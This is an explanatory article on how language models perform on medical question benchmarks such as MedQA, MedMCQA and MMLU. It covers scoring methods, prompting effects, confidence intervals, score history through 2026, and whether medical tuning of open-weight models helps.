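# How well language models answer medical questions, and how well the tests measure it

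## What a medical benchmark is and how a model is scored

Language models are the programs behind ChatGPT and similar assistants. Students, doctors and patients ask them medical questions, and since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, researchers have published hundreds of studies on how good the answers are. Many of these studies rely on benchmarks. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as a fixed dataset of tasks with an associated scoring procedure. Because the tasks and the scoring stay the same, people can compare one model with another, or a new version with an old one. A result such as "90% on a medical licensing exam" depends on several technical choices that don't affect a student's mark and that headlines rarely mention.

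### The models

A language model processes text as tokens, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. During training, the developer adjusts billions of numbers in the model, called parameters or weights, until it predicts the next token well across a huge body of text. To answer a question, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. The choice is usually partly random, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is.

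GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama are families of general-purpose models, built for any subject. A medically tuned model is a general-purpose model with further training on medical text or questions. Singhal, Azizi and colleagues made an early one, Med-PaLM, from Google's general-purpose Flan-PaLM by training a small set of extra parameters on examples from clinicians (*Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge*, 2022). An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. General-purpose and medically tuned models can both be open-weight, and Google's MedGemma is a medically tuned example.

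The "ChatGPT generation" means the chat models that companies ran on their own servers from late 2022, chiefly GPT-3.5, which powered the first ChatGPT, and GPT-4, released in March 2023. The "LLaMA generation" means the open-weight models that followed Meta's LLaMA, released in February 2023, including many that other groups tuned on medical data. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, began a different line of models, trained to reason at length before answering. Many published medical results still concern the two older generations, so a score is hard to interpret without the model's version and date.

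### From a question to a point

Here is an invented exam item in the usual style. The short patient case at its start is a vignette.

> A 46-year-old woman reports six months of tiredness, weight gain and constipation. Her pulse is 54 per minute and her skin is dry. Blood tests show high thyroid-stimulating hormone and low free thyroxine. Which drug is the best treatment? (A) Methimazole (B) Propranolol (C) Levothyroxine (D) Prednisone

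The tester's program puts this text into a prompt, the full input to the model, along with instructions about the form of the answer. *DiversityMedQA* (2024), a study of demographic bias, instructed models to begin with a rationale and end with "The answer is" and a letter. Suppose a model writes two sentences about an underactive thyroid and ends with "The answer is C." The program uses a pattern-matching rule to extract the C and compares it with the answer key, the list of answers that the test's makers count as correct. If C is correct, the model gets one point. The benchmark score is the average over all the items.

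Choosing from lettered options is a stilted way to test medical knowledge, but it avoids the problem of scoring free-text answers. "Levothyroxine", "replace the missing thyroid hormone" and "start her on T4" all express the same correct answer, and the best automatic tools for recognising that are language models themselves. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) calls this the Key Problem of the field. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks on all subjects and found that 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of the score.

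If a model writes "She needs levothyroxine" without giving a letter, a scoring rule that looks for a letter finds nothing, and a correct answer may earn no point. Testers can instead compare the probabilities that the model gives to A, B, C and D as its next token, but many companies do not expose those numbers, and the method leaves no room for written reasoning. Testers can also have a second language model read the response and report which option it chose, but that model's errors then affect the score. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) traces inconsistent multiple-choice results to choices like these about how to extract the answer.

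How much formatting affects a score depends heavily on the model. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports how often pattern matching failed on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, some of them medical. It failed on 21.8% of responses from the 3-billion-parameter Llama-3 and 0.1% from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma-3, so the smaller model's score partly measures formatting. In *ABCD* (2026), about 98% of responses from most models followed the required format. When a model gave no answer, the testers picked one at random, which would be right a quarter of the time on a four-option question.

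A model's score also depends on how the question is laid out. Biderman and colleagues tested older open-weight models on school science questions in two common formats. One lists lettered options, and the other has the model complete the question with the text of an answer. Mixtral-8x7B, from December 2023, scored 81.3% with the letters and 56.7% without them, while Falcon-7B scored 25.9% with them and 40.2% without. When two models' scores come from different reports, the gap between them may therefore reflect the prompts rather than the models.

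### Four ways of prompting

In zero-shot prompting, the simplest method, the model gets only the question and an instruction. In few-shot prompting, the tester first shows it a few solved questions. These examples convey the task and the expected form of answer without changing the model's parameters. Clinicians helped Singhal and colleagues choose and write their examples, typically five for consumer questions and three or fewer when each example also had to include the abstract of a research paper.

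In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. On the thyroid item, it would first write that high thyroid-stimulating hormone with low thyroxine points to a failing thyroid gland, and that the patient needs the missing hormone. It would then predict the letter from text that includes those sentences. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) got models to do this by including reasoning in the solved examples, which greatly improved large models' results on arithmetic word problems. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), the instruction "Let's think step by step" can have the same effect without any examples.

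Majority voting, or self-consistency, runs the same question several times and keeps the most common answer. If five runs on the thyroid item give C, C, A, C and D, the model's answer is C. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) hypothesizes that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, tend to agree on the final answer more often than mistaken ones do.

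How a model was prompted once made a large difference to its score. *From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024) collects results on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The original GPT-4 scored 78.9% with no examples in the prompt (zero-shot) and 81.4% with five. GPT-4 Turbo, from November 2023, reached 90.2% with Medprompt, a prompting method that combines examples similar to the question, written-out reasoning and a vote over several runs with the answer options shuffled. Later, o1-preview scored 96.0% zero-shot. Adding five examples lowered its score, but voting still helped.

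Asking a model to write out its reasoning can also make its answers worse. *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026) describes a test of MedGemma on 4,183 medical questions. Asking for reasoning turned 750 right answers wrong and 512 wrong answers right, a net loss of 238 questions, or 5.7 percentage points. In one case of organophosphate poisoning, the model named the condition and its antidote, atropine, but then kept reasoning and chose neostigmine, which would have made the patient worse. On tasks with clinical text, 82 of the 95 models in *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) did worse when told to work step by step, and the weaker models lost the most. These results don't show that reasoning is bad for medical answers in general, since o1-preview reasons by design and did very well. But the effect of a prompt has to be measured for each model and task, and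 a score reported without its prompting method is incomplete.

### Accuracy, chance and rare conditions

Accuracy is the share of items that a model gets right. The baseline for comparison is the chance level, the accuracy expected from random guessing, which is 25% with four options and 20% with five. GPT-NeoX-20B, an open-weight model from 2022, did no better than chance on MMLU's four-option questions when Biderman and colleagues used the lettered format, scoring 24.5%.

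Exam writers can spread the correct answers evenly across the letters, but diseases are not evenly distributed, so accuracy can be badly misleading when a model has to detect them. Suppose a model must decide whether each of 1,000 clinical notes mentions a certain condition, and 50 of them (5%) do. McKinney and colleagues point out that a program that always answers "no" is right on the other 950 and scores 95%, while missing every case.

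Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a model finds, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly clears. Reporting both reveals failures that accuracy can hide. Suppose 50 of 1,000 notes mention a condition. A program that always answers "no" is 95% accurate and has a specificity of 100%, but its sensitivity is 0%. A model that finds 40 of the 50 cases and raises 57 false alarms is only 93.3% accurate, but it has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 94%. Its false alarms still matter, because only 40 of the 97 notes it flags mention the condition.

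### How much a one-point lead is worth

The questions in a benchmark are a sample of those its makers could have asked, and another sample would have given a somewhat different score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard way to calculate this uncertainty. For a score *p* on *n* independent right-or-wrong questions, the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score.

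MedQA's test set has 1,273 questions. For a model that scores 90% on it:

- the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,273), or about 0.84 percentage points;
- the interval is 1.96 × 0.84, or about 1.6 points either side, so roughly 88.4% to 91.6%.

If researchers repeated the test many times, with new questions each time, about 95% of the intervals they computed this way would contain the true value.

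Suppose a rival model scores 91%, a lead of about 13 questions. If the two scores are treated as independent, the uncertainty on the difference is about 2.3 points either side, so the rival could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 points worse to 3.3 points better. When both models answered the same questions, Miller recommends calculating the difference on each question, which makes the comparison more precise by cancelling out the shared effect of easy and hard items. If the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, the uncertainty shrinks to about 1.6 points, which is still larger than the one-point lead.

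Real uncertainty is often larger. Questions that share a passage or a patient are not independent, and Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension benchmark. Randomness in the answers adds more uncertainty. Two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models, according to *evalci* (2026). Averaging over several answers to each question reduces this randomness. Lowering the temperature is more disputed. McKinney and colleagues suggest settings that minimise randomness, but Miller advises against changing the temperature just to get steadier scores, because it can change the score itself. In one of Miller's constructed examples, the expected result rises from 67% to 75% when the temperature drops to zero.

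Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Agreement between graders

Free-text answers have no letter to match, so people (or model judges, which are language models that grade other models' answers) mark them against a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. A score of this sort is only as good as the grading, and the usual check is whether two graders agree. Raw agreement flatters them when one verdict is much commoner than the other. Kappa corrects for this:

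κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for what chance alone would produce, and negative for anything worse.

Suppose two graders each mark 90% of criteria "met" and agree on 85% of all criteria. If they marked at random at those rates, both would say "met" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of criteria and "not met" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they would agree on 82% by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17. Out of 200 criteria, each grader rejects 20, but only five of those are the same. The graders barely agree on what counts as a failure, which is probably what a reader most wants to know. Because kappa depends so much on how unevenly the verdicts split between "met" and "not met", it is best read alongside the raw agreement.

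### Construct validity and the main kinds of test

A test can give a precise score and still measure the wrong ability. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure. A written driving test, for instance, is a fair measure of whether someone knows the rules of the road, but it is a poor measure of whether they can park. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to medicine. Licensing exams have been refined on human candidates for decades and serve as a proxy for their readiness, but Alaa and colleagues see no compelling reason to assume that the exams are also a proxy for the readiness of language models.

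Researchers have responded with tests that sit closer to medical work, at the price of harder scoring. Six kinds cover most of the field.

| Kind of test | What the model receives | What decides the score |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | A question or vignette with lettered options | A match with the answer key |
| Literature questions | A research question or health claim, often with a paper's abstract | A match with an expert label such as yes, no or maybe |
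| Free-text answers | A question as a patient or doctor might type it | Clinicians' or a model judge's marks, often against a rubric |
| Staged cases | A case that unfolds in steps or through conversation | The diagnosis, and sometimes the questions and tests that led to it |
| Patient records | Notes and results from real care | Agreement with the recorded outcome or with physicians |
| Trials with users | Whatever the participants choose to ask | What people conclude or do with the model's help, compared with people without it |

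Alaa and colleagues looked at the evaluation data used in the 100 most cited papers on medical language models from the five years before their study. About 60% of the studies used public benchmarks made from medical exams, and 40% used real hospital data. MedQA was the most common choice.

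## Medical exam questions and how models came to pass them

Most reports that a language model has passed a medical exam are based on one of three collections of multiple-choice questions: MedQA, MedMCQA and the medical subjects of MMLU. Examiners and exam-preparation companies wrote the questions for people, and AI researchers later gathered them from websites and books. The best score on MedQA rose from 36.7% in 2020, not far above guessing, to about 97% in October 2026.

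### Where the questions come from

Jin, Pan and colleagues (*What Disease does this Patient Have?*, 2020) took MedQA's English questions from three websites that prepare students for the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), the series of exams doctors must pass to practise in the US. They removed duplicates and randomly split the remaining 12,723 questions into 10,178 for training, 1,272 for development and 1,273 for the final test. MedQA also has Chinese-language parts from mainland China and Taiwan, but "a MedQA score" usually means the score on the 1,273 English test questions.

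To stay within fair-use law, the researchers deleted one wrong option at random from each English question, leaving four. This makes the test easier. The model that Singhal and colleagues tested in 2022 scored 67.6% with four options and 62.0% on a version with five.

Nearly all the English questions describe a patient. Jin and colleagues classified 100 of them and found only two that asked for a single fact. Many of the rest take two steps. One describes a 57-year-old man with a wasted, weak arm and a stiff leg, and asks what is associated with the cause of his symptoms. The test-taker has to recognise amyotrophic lateral sclerosis and then remember that mutations in the SOD1 gene can cause it.

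*MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) is much larger, with 193,155 questions in 21 subjects. The questions come from mock tests and from two exams, AIIMS PG and NEET PG, in which Indian medical graduates compete for postgraduate places. Pal and colleagues split the questions by exam, using mock tests for training, 4,183 NEET PG questions for development and 6,150 AIIMS PG questions for the test. Exams tend to repeat questions, so a random split like MedQA's can put near-copies of training questions into the test. Pal and colleagues also removed development and test questions whose wording closely matched another question.

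MedMCQA's questions are short, averaging about 13 tokens compared with 117 for MedQA, and many test only recall, such as which drug is a selective COX-2 inhibitor. *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical tests that includes MedMCQA, also lists diagnosis, comparison and arithmetic among the skills it covers. Singhal and colleagues reported their MedMCQA result on the development questions, so two published scores may come from different sets of questions.

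Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues had students collect free online questions for MMLU, the test introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). Singhal and colleagues chose six of its 57 subjects as medically relevant: anatomy, clinical knowledge, college medicine, medical genetics, professional medicine and college biology. Together they have 1,089 test questions. The label "medical" is loose, since one college medicine question is about what determines success in sport. Some subjects are also small. Medical genetics has 100 questions, so a score of 90% has an uncertainty of about six points either side.

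| | MedQA (English) | MedMCQA | MMLU medical subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Three US exam-preparation sites | Indian entrance exams and mock tests | Free practice questions |
| Size | 12,723, including 1,273 for the test | 193,155, including 6,150 for the test | 1,089 for the test |
| Options | Four (a five-option version exists) | Four | Four |
| Answer key | The source's correct option | The source's correct option, with an explanation | The source's correct option |
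| Human yardstick | USMLE pass mark, about 60% | Top candidates average 90% | About 87% for a USMLE candidate at the 95th percentile (professional medicine only) |

None of the three has a pass mark of its own. USMLE candidates typically need about 60% of answers right, and researchers borrow that figure for MedQA, although MedQA is a mix of practice questions rather than an actual exam. Jin and colleagues left out a human score because scores vary so much, with the best students getting almost everything right and others failing. The Indian exams rank candidates against each other, so the qualifying mark depends on how well the other candidates do. The 87% for MMLU represents an outstanding candidate's score, though it is sometimes mistaken for a pass mark.

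### Scores before ChatGPT

In 2020, systems used a search program to look for relevant paragraphs in 18 medical textbooks and a small language model to read them and choose an option. The best of these systems scored 36.7% on MedQA's English test. A search program alone, which picked the option that best matched the textbooks, scored 36.1%. The search was much of the problem. Two doctors checked the top 25 paragraphs for each of 100 questions and found nothing useful for 68 of the questions.

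Results on the other collections were similar. GPT-3 averaged 43.9% across all of MMLU in 2020, and in March 2022 Pal and colleagues' best system reached 47% on MedMCQA. By October 2022, OpenAI's Codex, a relative of GPT-3 trained on computer code, had scored about 72% on MMLU's clinical knowledge and college medicine questions when the prompt included five solved examples, according to *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022).

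A jump of 17 points on MedQA came in December 2022, weeks after ChatGPT's release, from Google's PaLM models. Singhal and colleagues' results show where it came from:

- With 8 billion parameters and five examples in the prompt, PaLM scored 25.7%, which is about chance. With 540 billion it scored 58.9%.
- Flan-PaLM, the version of the large model that Google had trained to follow instructions, scored 60.3%.
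- Asking Flan-PaLM to write out its reasoning changed nothing: 60.3% again.
- A majority vote over 11 written-out answers raised the score to 67.6%.

The previous best score was 50.3%, set by PubMedGPT, a far smaller model trained only on biomedical text. Most of the improvement therefore came from Flan-PaLM's larger size, and voting raised its score from borderline to a clear pass. On MedMCQA, voting added only about one point, for a final score of 57.6%.

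The 67.6% is Flan-PaLM's score, though people often credit it to Med-PaLM, the medically tuned version. Singhal and colleagues made Med-PaLM to write better answers to patients, and they had not finished analysing how the tuning affected its multiple-choice accuracy.

### A passing score with poor answers

They had good reason to work on the writing. The same team took 140 health questions of the kind that people type into a search engine, such as "How serious is atrial fibrillation?", and collected answers from Flan-PaLM, Med-PaLM and a panel of clinicians. Nine other clinicians then rated the answers without knowing who or what had written them. These are the figures from the final version that Singhal and colleagues published in July 2023:

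| Share of answers that, in the raters' view… | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| agreed with scientific consensus | 61.9% | 92.6% | 92.9% |
| could lead to harm | 29.7% | 5.9% | 5.7% |
| left out important information | 47.6% | 15.3% | 11.1% |
| contained incorrect or inappropriate material | 16.1% | 18.7% | 1.4% |

Flan-PaLM held the record on every multiple-choice question set in the study, yet raters thought nearly a third of its written answers could harm someone. Choosing the best of four options does not require a model to decide what to mention, what to warn about or when to send someone to a doctor.

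Med-PaLM's improvement came from tuning on only 40 example questions with answers by clinicians. So few examples are unlikely to have added much medical knowledge, so the tuning probably taught the model to use what it already had. But Med-PaLM's answers contained wrong or inappropriate material slightly more often than Flan-PaLM's, and far more often than the clinicians'. Singhal and colleagues suggest that longer answers leave out less but give the model more chances to make mistakes.

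Only one clinician rated each answer, so nobody could check how far the raters agreed, and the harm ratings were guesses about what a reader might do. The small gaps between Med-PaLM and the clinicians are therefore weak evidence that their answers were equally good. The gap between Flan-PaLM and the other two is too wide for these weaknesses to explain. Five people without medical training also rated the answers. They found 60.6% of Flan-PaLM's answers helpful, compared with 80.3% of Med-PaLM's and 91.1% of the clinicians'.

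### ChatGPT and the US licensing exam

Two studies from February 2023 led to headlines that ChatGPT had passed the medical licensing exam. Both tested the original ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5, and neither used MedQA.

In *Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE*, Kung and colleagues tested ChatGPT on 350 of the 376 sample questions that the exam's organisers had published in June 2022, leaving out those that depended on images. They asked each question in three ways: as an open question, as multiple choice, and as multiple choice with a request to justify the answer. Two physicians marked each response as accurate, inaccurate or indeterminate, and a third settled disagreements. "Indeterminate" covered responses that did not commit to an answer.

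On open questions from Step 1, the part of the exam on basic science, ChatGPT scored about 75% if the indeterminate responses were left out and about 45% if they counted as wrong. A student who leaves a question blank gets no credit for it, so the lower figure is the fairer comparison with the pass mark of about 60%. The study concluded that ChatGPT performed "at or near" the passing threshold.

Gilson and colleagues, in *How Does ChatGPT Perform on the United States Medical Licensing Examination?*, tested ChatGPT on four sets of multiple-choice questions, again without images. Two sets came from AMBOSS, a commercial study site that is also one of MedQA's sources, and two came from the free practice material of the board that helps run the exam. ChatGPT got 44% and 42% on the AMBOSS sets and 64.4% and 57.8% on the board's, so it scored above 60% on only one of the four.

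An accurate headline would have been "ChatGPT scores near the pass mark, depending on the questions and the marking". The result was still remarkable, because ChatGPT had no special medical training and anyone could use it. GPT-4 overtook it within weeks, and the result is no guide to current models.

### Med-PaLM 2, GPT-4 and Medprompt

In March 2023, Google announced that Med-PaLM 2 had scored 85% on US licensing-style questions, according to *Exploring Capabilities of Large Language Models such as ChatGPT in Radiation Oncology*. The figure later rose to 86.5% on MedQA, a result that *Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* dates to June 2023. Med-PaLM 2 combined a stronger general-purpose model, PaLM 2, with further training on medical questions and a prompting method called ensemble refinement, in which the model writes several answers and then uses them to write a better one.

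GPT-4 came out in the same month. With ordinary prompts it scored around 80% on MedQA, so for a while the medically tuned model was ahead. Then, in November 2023, Nori and colleagues at Microsoft published *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, which introduced Medprompt. The method leaves the model's parameters alone and puts all the effort into the prompt. The first two steps happen once, before the test:

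1. GPT-4 answers the questions in MedQA's training set and writes out its reasoning. The program keeps the reasoning only where the final answer matches the key.
2. A second model converts each training question into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that questions with similar content get similar numbers.
3. For each test question, the program finds the five training questions with the closest embeddings and puts them in the prompt, along with GPT-4's own reasoning and the correct answers.
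4. GPT-4 reasons through the test question and picks an option. It does this five times, with the options in a different order each time.
5. The option with the most votes becomes the final answer.

The shuffling in step 4 counters models' known tendency to favour an option because of its position. A model that always picks "B" will spread its votes over different answers, while one that knows the answer will pick it wherever it appears. Medprompt raised GPT-4's score to 90.2%. The written reasoning contributed about three points, more than any other component.

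This was a strong result for general-purpose models, but it depended on thousands of solved questions in the same style as the test and on several runs for each answer. Someone who typed a single question into ChatGPT in 2023 had neither the solved questions nor the repeated runs.

OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, made most of this machinery unnecessary: it reached 96.0% with no examples at all.

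Scores have also risen outside MedQA. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 models on the same 2,815 questions from a Chinese exam for medical students. GPT-3.5 got 56.7% right, GPT-4 78.7%, GPT-4o 85.5% and o1 90.7%. Memorised answers are unlikely to explain these gains, because the questions were not public.

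### MedQA in October 2026

*Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 decision models with 15 configurations of ordinary generative models on all 1,273 MedQA test questions. Each configuration was a model with a particular reasoning setting. A decision model is a newer kind of system that takes a question with fixed options and returns its choice, along with a probability for each option, without writing any text. The tests ran between 6 and 12 October 2026.

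Every model received the question and its four options, with no examples, no search and no images. The researchers repeated a request up to ten times if it failed or produced an invalid response, and accepted the first valid answer, right or wrong. A selection of the results:

| Model | Type | Correct out of 1,273 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, low effort | Generative | 1,233 | 96.9% |
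| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | Generative | 1,232 | 96.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, low effort | Generative | 1,216 | 95.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, low effort | Generative | 1,211 | 95.1% |
| Kimi K2.5, reasoning on | Generative | 1,203 | 94.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | Decision | 1,134 | 89.1% |
| Kimi K2.5, reasoning off | Generative | 1,082 | 85.0% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5, no reasoning | Generative | 997 | 78.3% |
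| Kev 4B | Decision | 862 | 67.7% |

The lowest score in the study matches the record of December 2022. Reasoning still matters a great deal. Kimi K2.5 scored 9.5 points lower when the researchers switched off its reasoning. Increasing the reasoning effort mattered much less. In three models tested at both a lower and a higher effort setting, scores changed by between −0.9 and +1.3 points, and none of the differences was statistically clear.

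Technical failures could still distort a score. GLM-5's score rose from 89.7% on first attempts to 95.0% after retries. But removing 108 questions that may have lost an image when they were added to MedQA changed no model's score by much more than a point.

The decision models were less accurate than most of the generative models, but they were fast and cheap. The cheapest cost less than one US cent per 1,000 questions, compared with about 86 cents for GPT-6.1 Sol.

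Freyer and colleagues ran each decision model three times. Four never changed an answer between runs. Solar Decide was the least consistent, changing its answer at least once on about 98 questions, but its accuracy barely moved, at 82.6%, 82.3% and 82.8%. The generative models ran only once, so the study didn't measure their consistency.

The probabilities allowed a check of calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. A decision model called JEV gave 877 answers a probability of at least 90%. Its average confidence on these was 98.2%, and 98.3% of them were correct. Solar Decide's average confidence on its answers in the same range was 97.9%, but only 89.2% were correct. Accepting every answer with a probability of at least 90% would therefore let through many more errors with some models than with others. With Solar Decide Flash, the worst of them,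 96 of the 752 accepted answers would be wrong.

### Saturation

MedQA is now saturated for the best models, meaning they score so high that it no longer separates them. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash differ by one question. The 95% interval for GPT-6.1 Sol runs from 95.8% to 97.7% and overlaps the intervals of several lower-scoring models. The best models answer about 11 more questions correctly than o1-preview, which scored 96.0% two years earlier.

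The list also left out stronger models. Freyer and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to help write their code but did not test that model. Astra might have scored a little higher, but GPT-6.1 Sol missed only 40 questions, which left little room for improvement. Some of MedQA's answers are wrong, and the questions may have been in the models' training data, so the last few points might not reflect medical knowledge.

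Whether MedQA is saturated depends on which models are compared. Among the 13 decision models, whose scores ran from 68% to 89%, 61 of the 78 pairs differed by more than chance would explain, even after correcting for the number of comparisons. MedQA remains a reasonable test for small, cheap or fast models, and a low score is still informative, but the test is almost no help to a hospital choosing between two leading models.

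One response is to write a harder exam. *MedXpertQA* (2025) collects 4,460 questions across 17 specialties from exams at or above licensing level, and 2,005 of the questions include images. A harder exam lets strong models' scores differ again, until those models score near the top on it too. It is also still an exam, and its questions are no closer to the ones patients ask.

### Ranking models with fewer questions

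Fixed tests also waste questions. A strong model gets nearly every easy question right, so each easy question reveals almost nothing about it. Adaptive testing, already used in some professional exams for people, picks each question based on the answers so far. Zheng and colleagues applied it to language models, using the Chinese exam mentioned above.

The method needs to know in advance how hard each question is. More than 40,000 medical students had already taken the exam, and their answers supplied two numbers per question: its difficulty β, and its discrimination α, which measures how sharply it separates stronger from weaker candidates. For a test-taker of ability θ, the chance of a correct answer is

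P = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β)))

Ability and difficulty share one scale, on which 0 is the ability of the average student. If ability θ equals difficulty β, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. For a typical question from this exam, with β close to 0 and discrimination α close to 1, the formula predicts a 56% chance for GPT-3.5, whose estimated ability was 0.25, and 90% for o1, whose estimated ability was 2.25. Both predictions are very close to the models' real scores on all 2,815 questions.

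The test starts with a random question. After each answer, the program updates its estimate of θ and picks the unused question that should reduce the uncertainty most, usually one the model has a fair chance of getting wrong. It stops when the standard error of the estimate falls to about 0.3.

The short tests used 37 questions on average, or 1.3% of the full set, and cut the time per model from nearly seven hours to about eight minutes. Their ability estimates correlated at 0.988 with those from the full set and ranked the 38 models in the same order.

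That perfect ranking is surprisingly good, because neighbouring models often differed by less than 0.05 on the ability scale, far less than the standard error, and a few should have swapped places by chance. The broad ranking is believable, but another team should repeat the test before anyone relies on the exact order.

Much of the saving also comes from asking fewer questions. In a simulation, the adaptive method needed 58 questions to reach a set level of precision and random selection needed 89, both far fewer than 2,815. Adaptive selection helped most in ranking the strongest models, because random tests contained too few hard questions and placed o1 third instead of first.

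Even so, the adaptive test needed 73 questions for o1 and only 23 for GPT-3.5. The hardest question in the set has a difficulty of 1.44, below o1's ability of 2.25, so none of the questions were hard enough for o1. Adaptive testing uses existing questions more efficiently, but it can't fix an exam that has become too easy. It also can't be applied to MedQA as it stands, because Jin and colleagues did not collect the human answers that would show how hard each question is.

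## Open-weight and medically tuned models compared with general-purpose ones

GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the two highest scorers in Freyer and colleagues' October 2026 test on MedQA, run only on servers that their makers control. A hospital that uses either model must send its questions, including any patient details, to an outside company. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024) lists privacy as an obstacle to routine clinical use, along with high fees and secrecy about how the companies train their models.

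A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines, so it doesn't have to send patient records to an outside company. Researchers can also keep the same version for years and repeat an experiment on it, whereas a company can change or retire a hosted model at any time.

The savings from open-weight models are less certain. *Medmarks* ran them on up to eight H100 chips and estimated the cost at $2 per chip per hour, or $16 an hour for all eight. That could be cheap for a busy hospital but very expensive for a clinic that asks ten questions a day. The privacy argument is also weaker than it was in 2023. According to Spichak's *Generalist Versus Specialist* (2026), many hospitals now offer their physicians AI assistants that are built on general-purpose models and that the sellers advertise as complying with US health-privacy law.

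### How a Llama model becomes a medical one

Developers usually start from a finished general-purpose model, called the base model, and train it further in two stages.

The first stage is continued pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token as in its original training, but on medical text. If a paper says that an underactive thyroid often causes weight gain, training on it makes the model slightly more likely to complete that sentence with "weight gain".

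The second stage uses pairs of questions and answers. The model reads a question, and training adjusts its parameters to make the tokens of the correct answer more probable. In symbols, training reduces the loss

L = −Σ log P(aₜ | question, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

where aₜ is the answer's t-th token. The question's own tokens don't count towards the loss. To save memory, developers often freeze the original parameters and train a small set of added ones.

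In 2023, Wu, Lin and colleagues introduced PMC-LLaMA. They trained a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model in two stages, first on 4.8 million biomedical papers and 30,000 medical textbooks, then on medical questions, explanations and dialogues. They reported that it beat ChatGPT on medical question sets. The same year, Chen and colleagues introduced Meditron, based on the 7- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. They trained it first on PubMed articles and clinical guidelines from bodies such as the World Health Organization, then on the practice questions that come with benchmarks such as MedMCQA.

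The second stage makes the results harder to interpret because a benchmark's training questions resemble its test questions in style and subject. After training on thousands of them, a model could score higher because of better medical knowledge or because of familiarity with the exam.

### What untuned open-weight models could do

Llama models did fairly well on medical questions even without this training. In *Can large language models reason about medical questions?*, first released in 2022 and published in 2024, Liévin and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and several open-weight models write out their reasoning. GPT-3.5 scored 60.2% on MedQA with solved examples and voting, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 62.5%, both just above the borrowed pass mark of 60%. Experts who read the reasoning found that InstructGPT, an early GPT-3.5 model, could often recall the right facts and reason from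 them.

By 2025 an open-weight model had caught up with the original GPT-4 on difficult diagnostic cases. Buckley and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 405B, a general-purpose model released in July 2024, on 70 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Its list of possible diagnoses included the correct one in 70% of cases, compared with 64% for GPT-4. The difference of about four cases is too small to show that Llama was better. Llama also listed the correct diagnosis in 73% of 22 newer cases published after its training ended, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the result. But GPT-4 was already two years old, and OpenAI had released stronger models.

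### Testing the claim that medical tuning helps

Developers of medically tuned models typically reported that tuning improved performance. Jeong and colleagues tested this by comparing seven tuned models, including both sizes of Meditron, with the base models they were built from, so the two models in each pair differed only in medical training. They used 13 sets of multiple-choice questions, including MedQA, MedMCQA and nine MMLU subjects.

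The researchers chose a prompt for each model separately by testing 110 combinations of 11 layouts and 10 sets of three solved examples on up to 500 practice questions and keeping the one that worked best. To allow for chance, they drew 10,000 random resamples of the test questions and recalculated the gap between the two models' scores each time. They counted a model as the winner only if the middle 95% of those gaps all favored it.

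With three examples in the prompt, the medically tuned models beat their base models in 12.1% of comparisons, tied in 49.8% and lost in 38.2%. Only BioMistral-7B won more often than it lost both with and without examples, but neither it nor its base model scored well.

Meditron's larger version, tested without examples in the prompt, beat Llama 2 on none of the 13 question sets and lost on five. Formatting was part of the problem. The longer follow-up, *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024), reports that when both models had to choose among the answer letters, Meditron won on four sets and lost on three.

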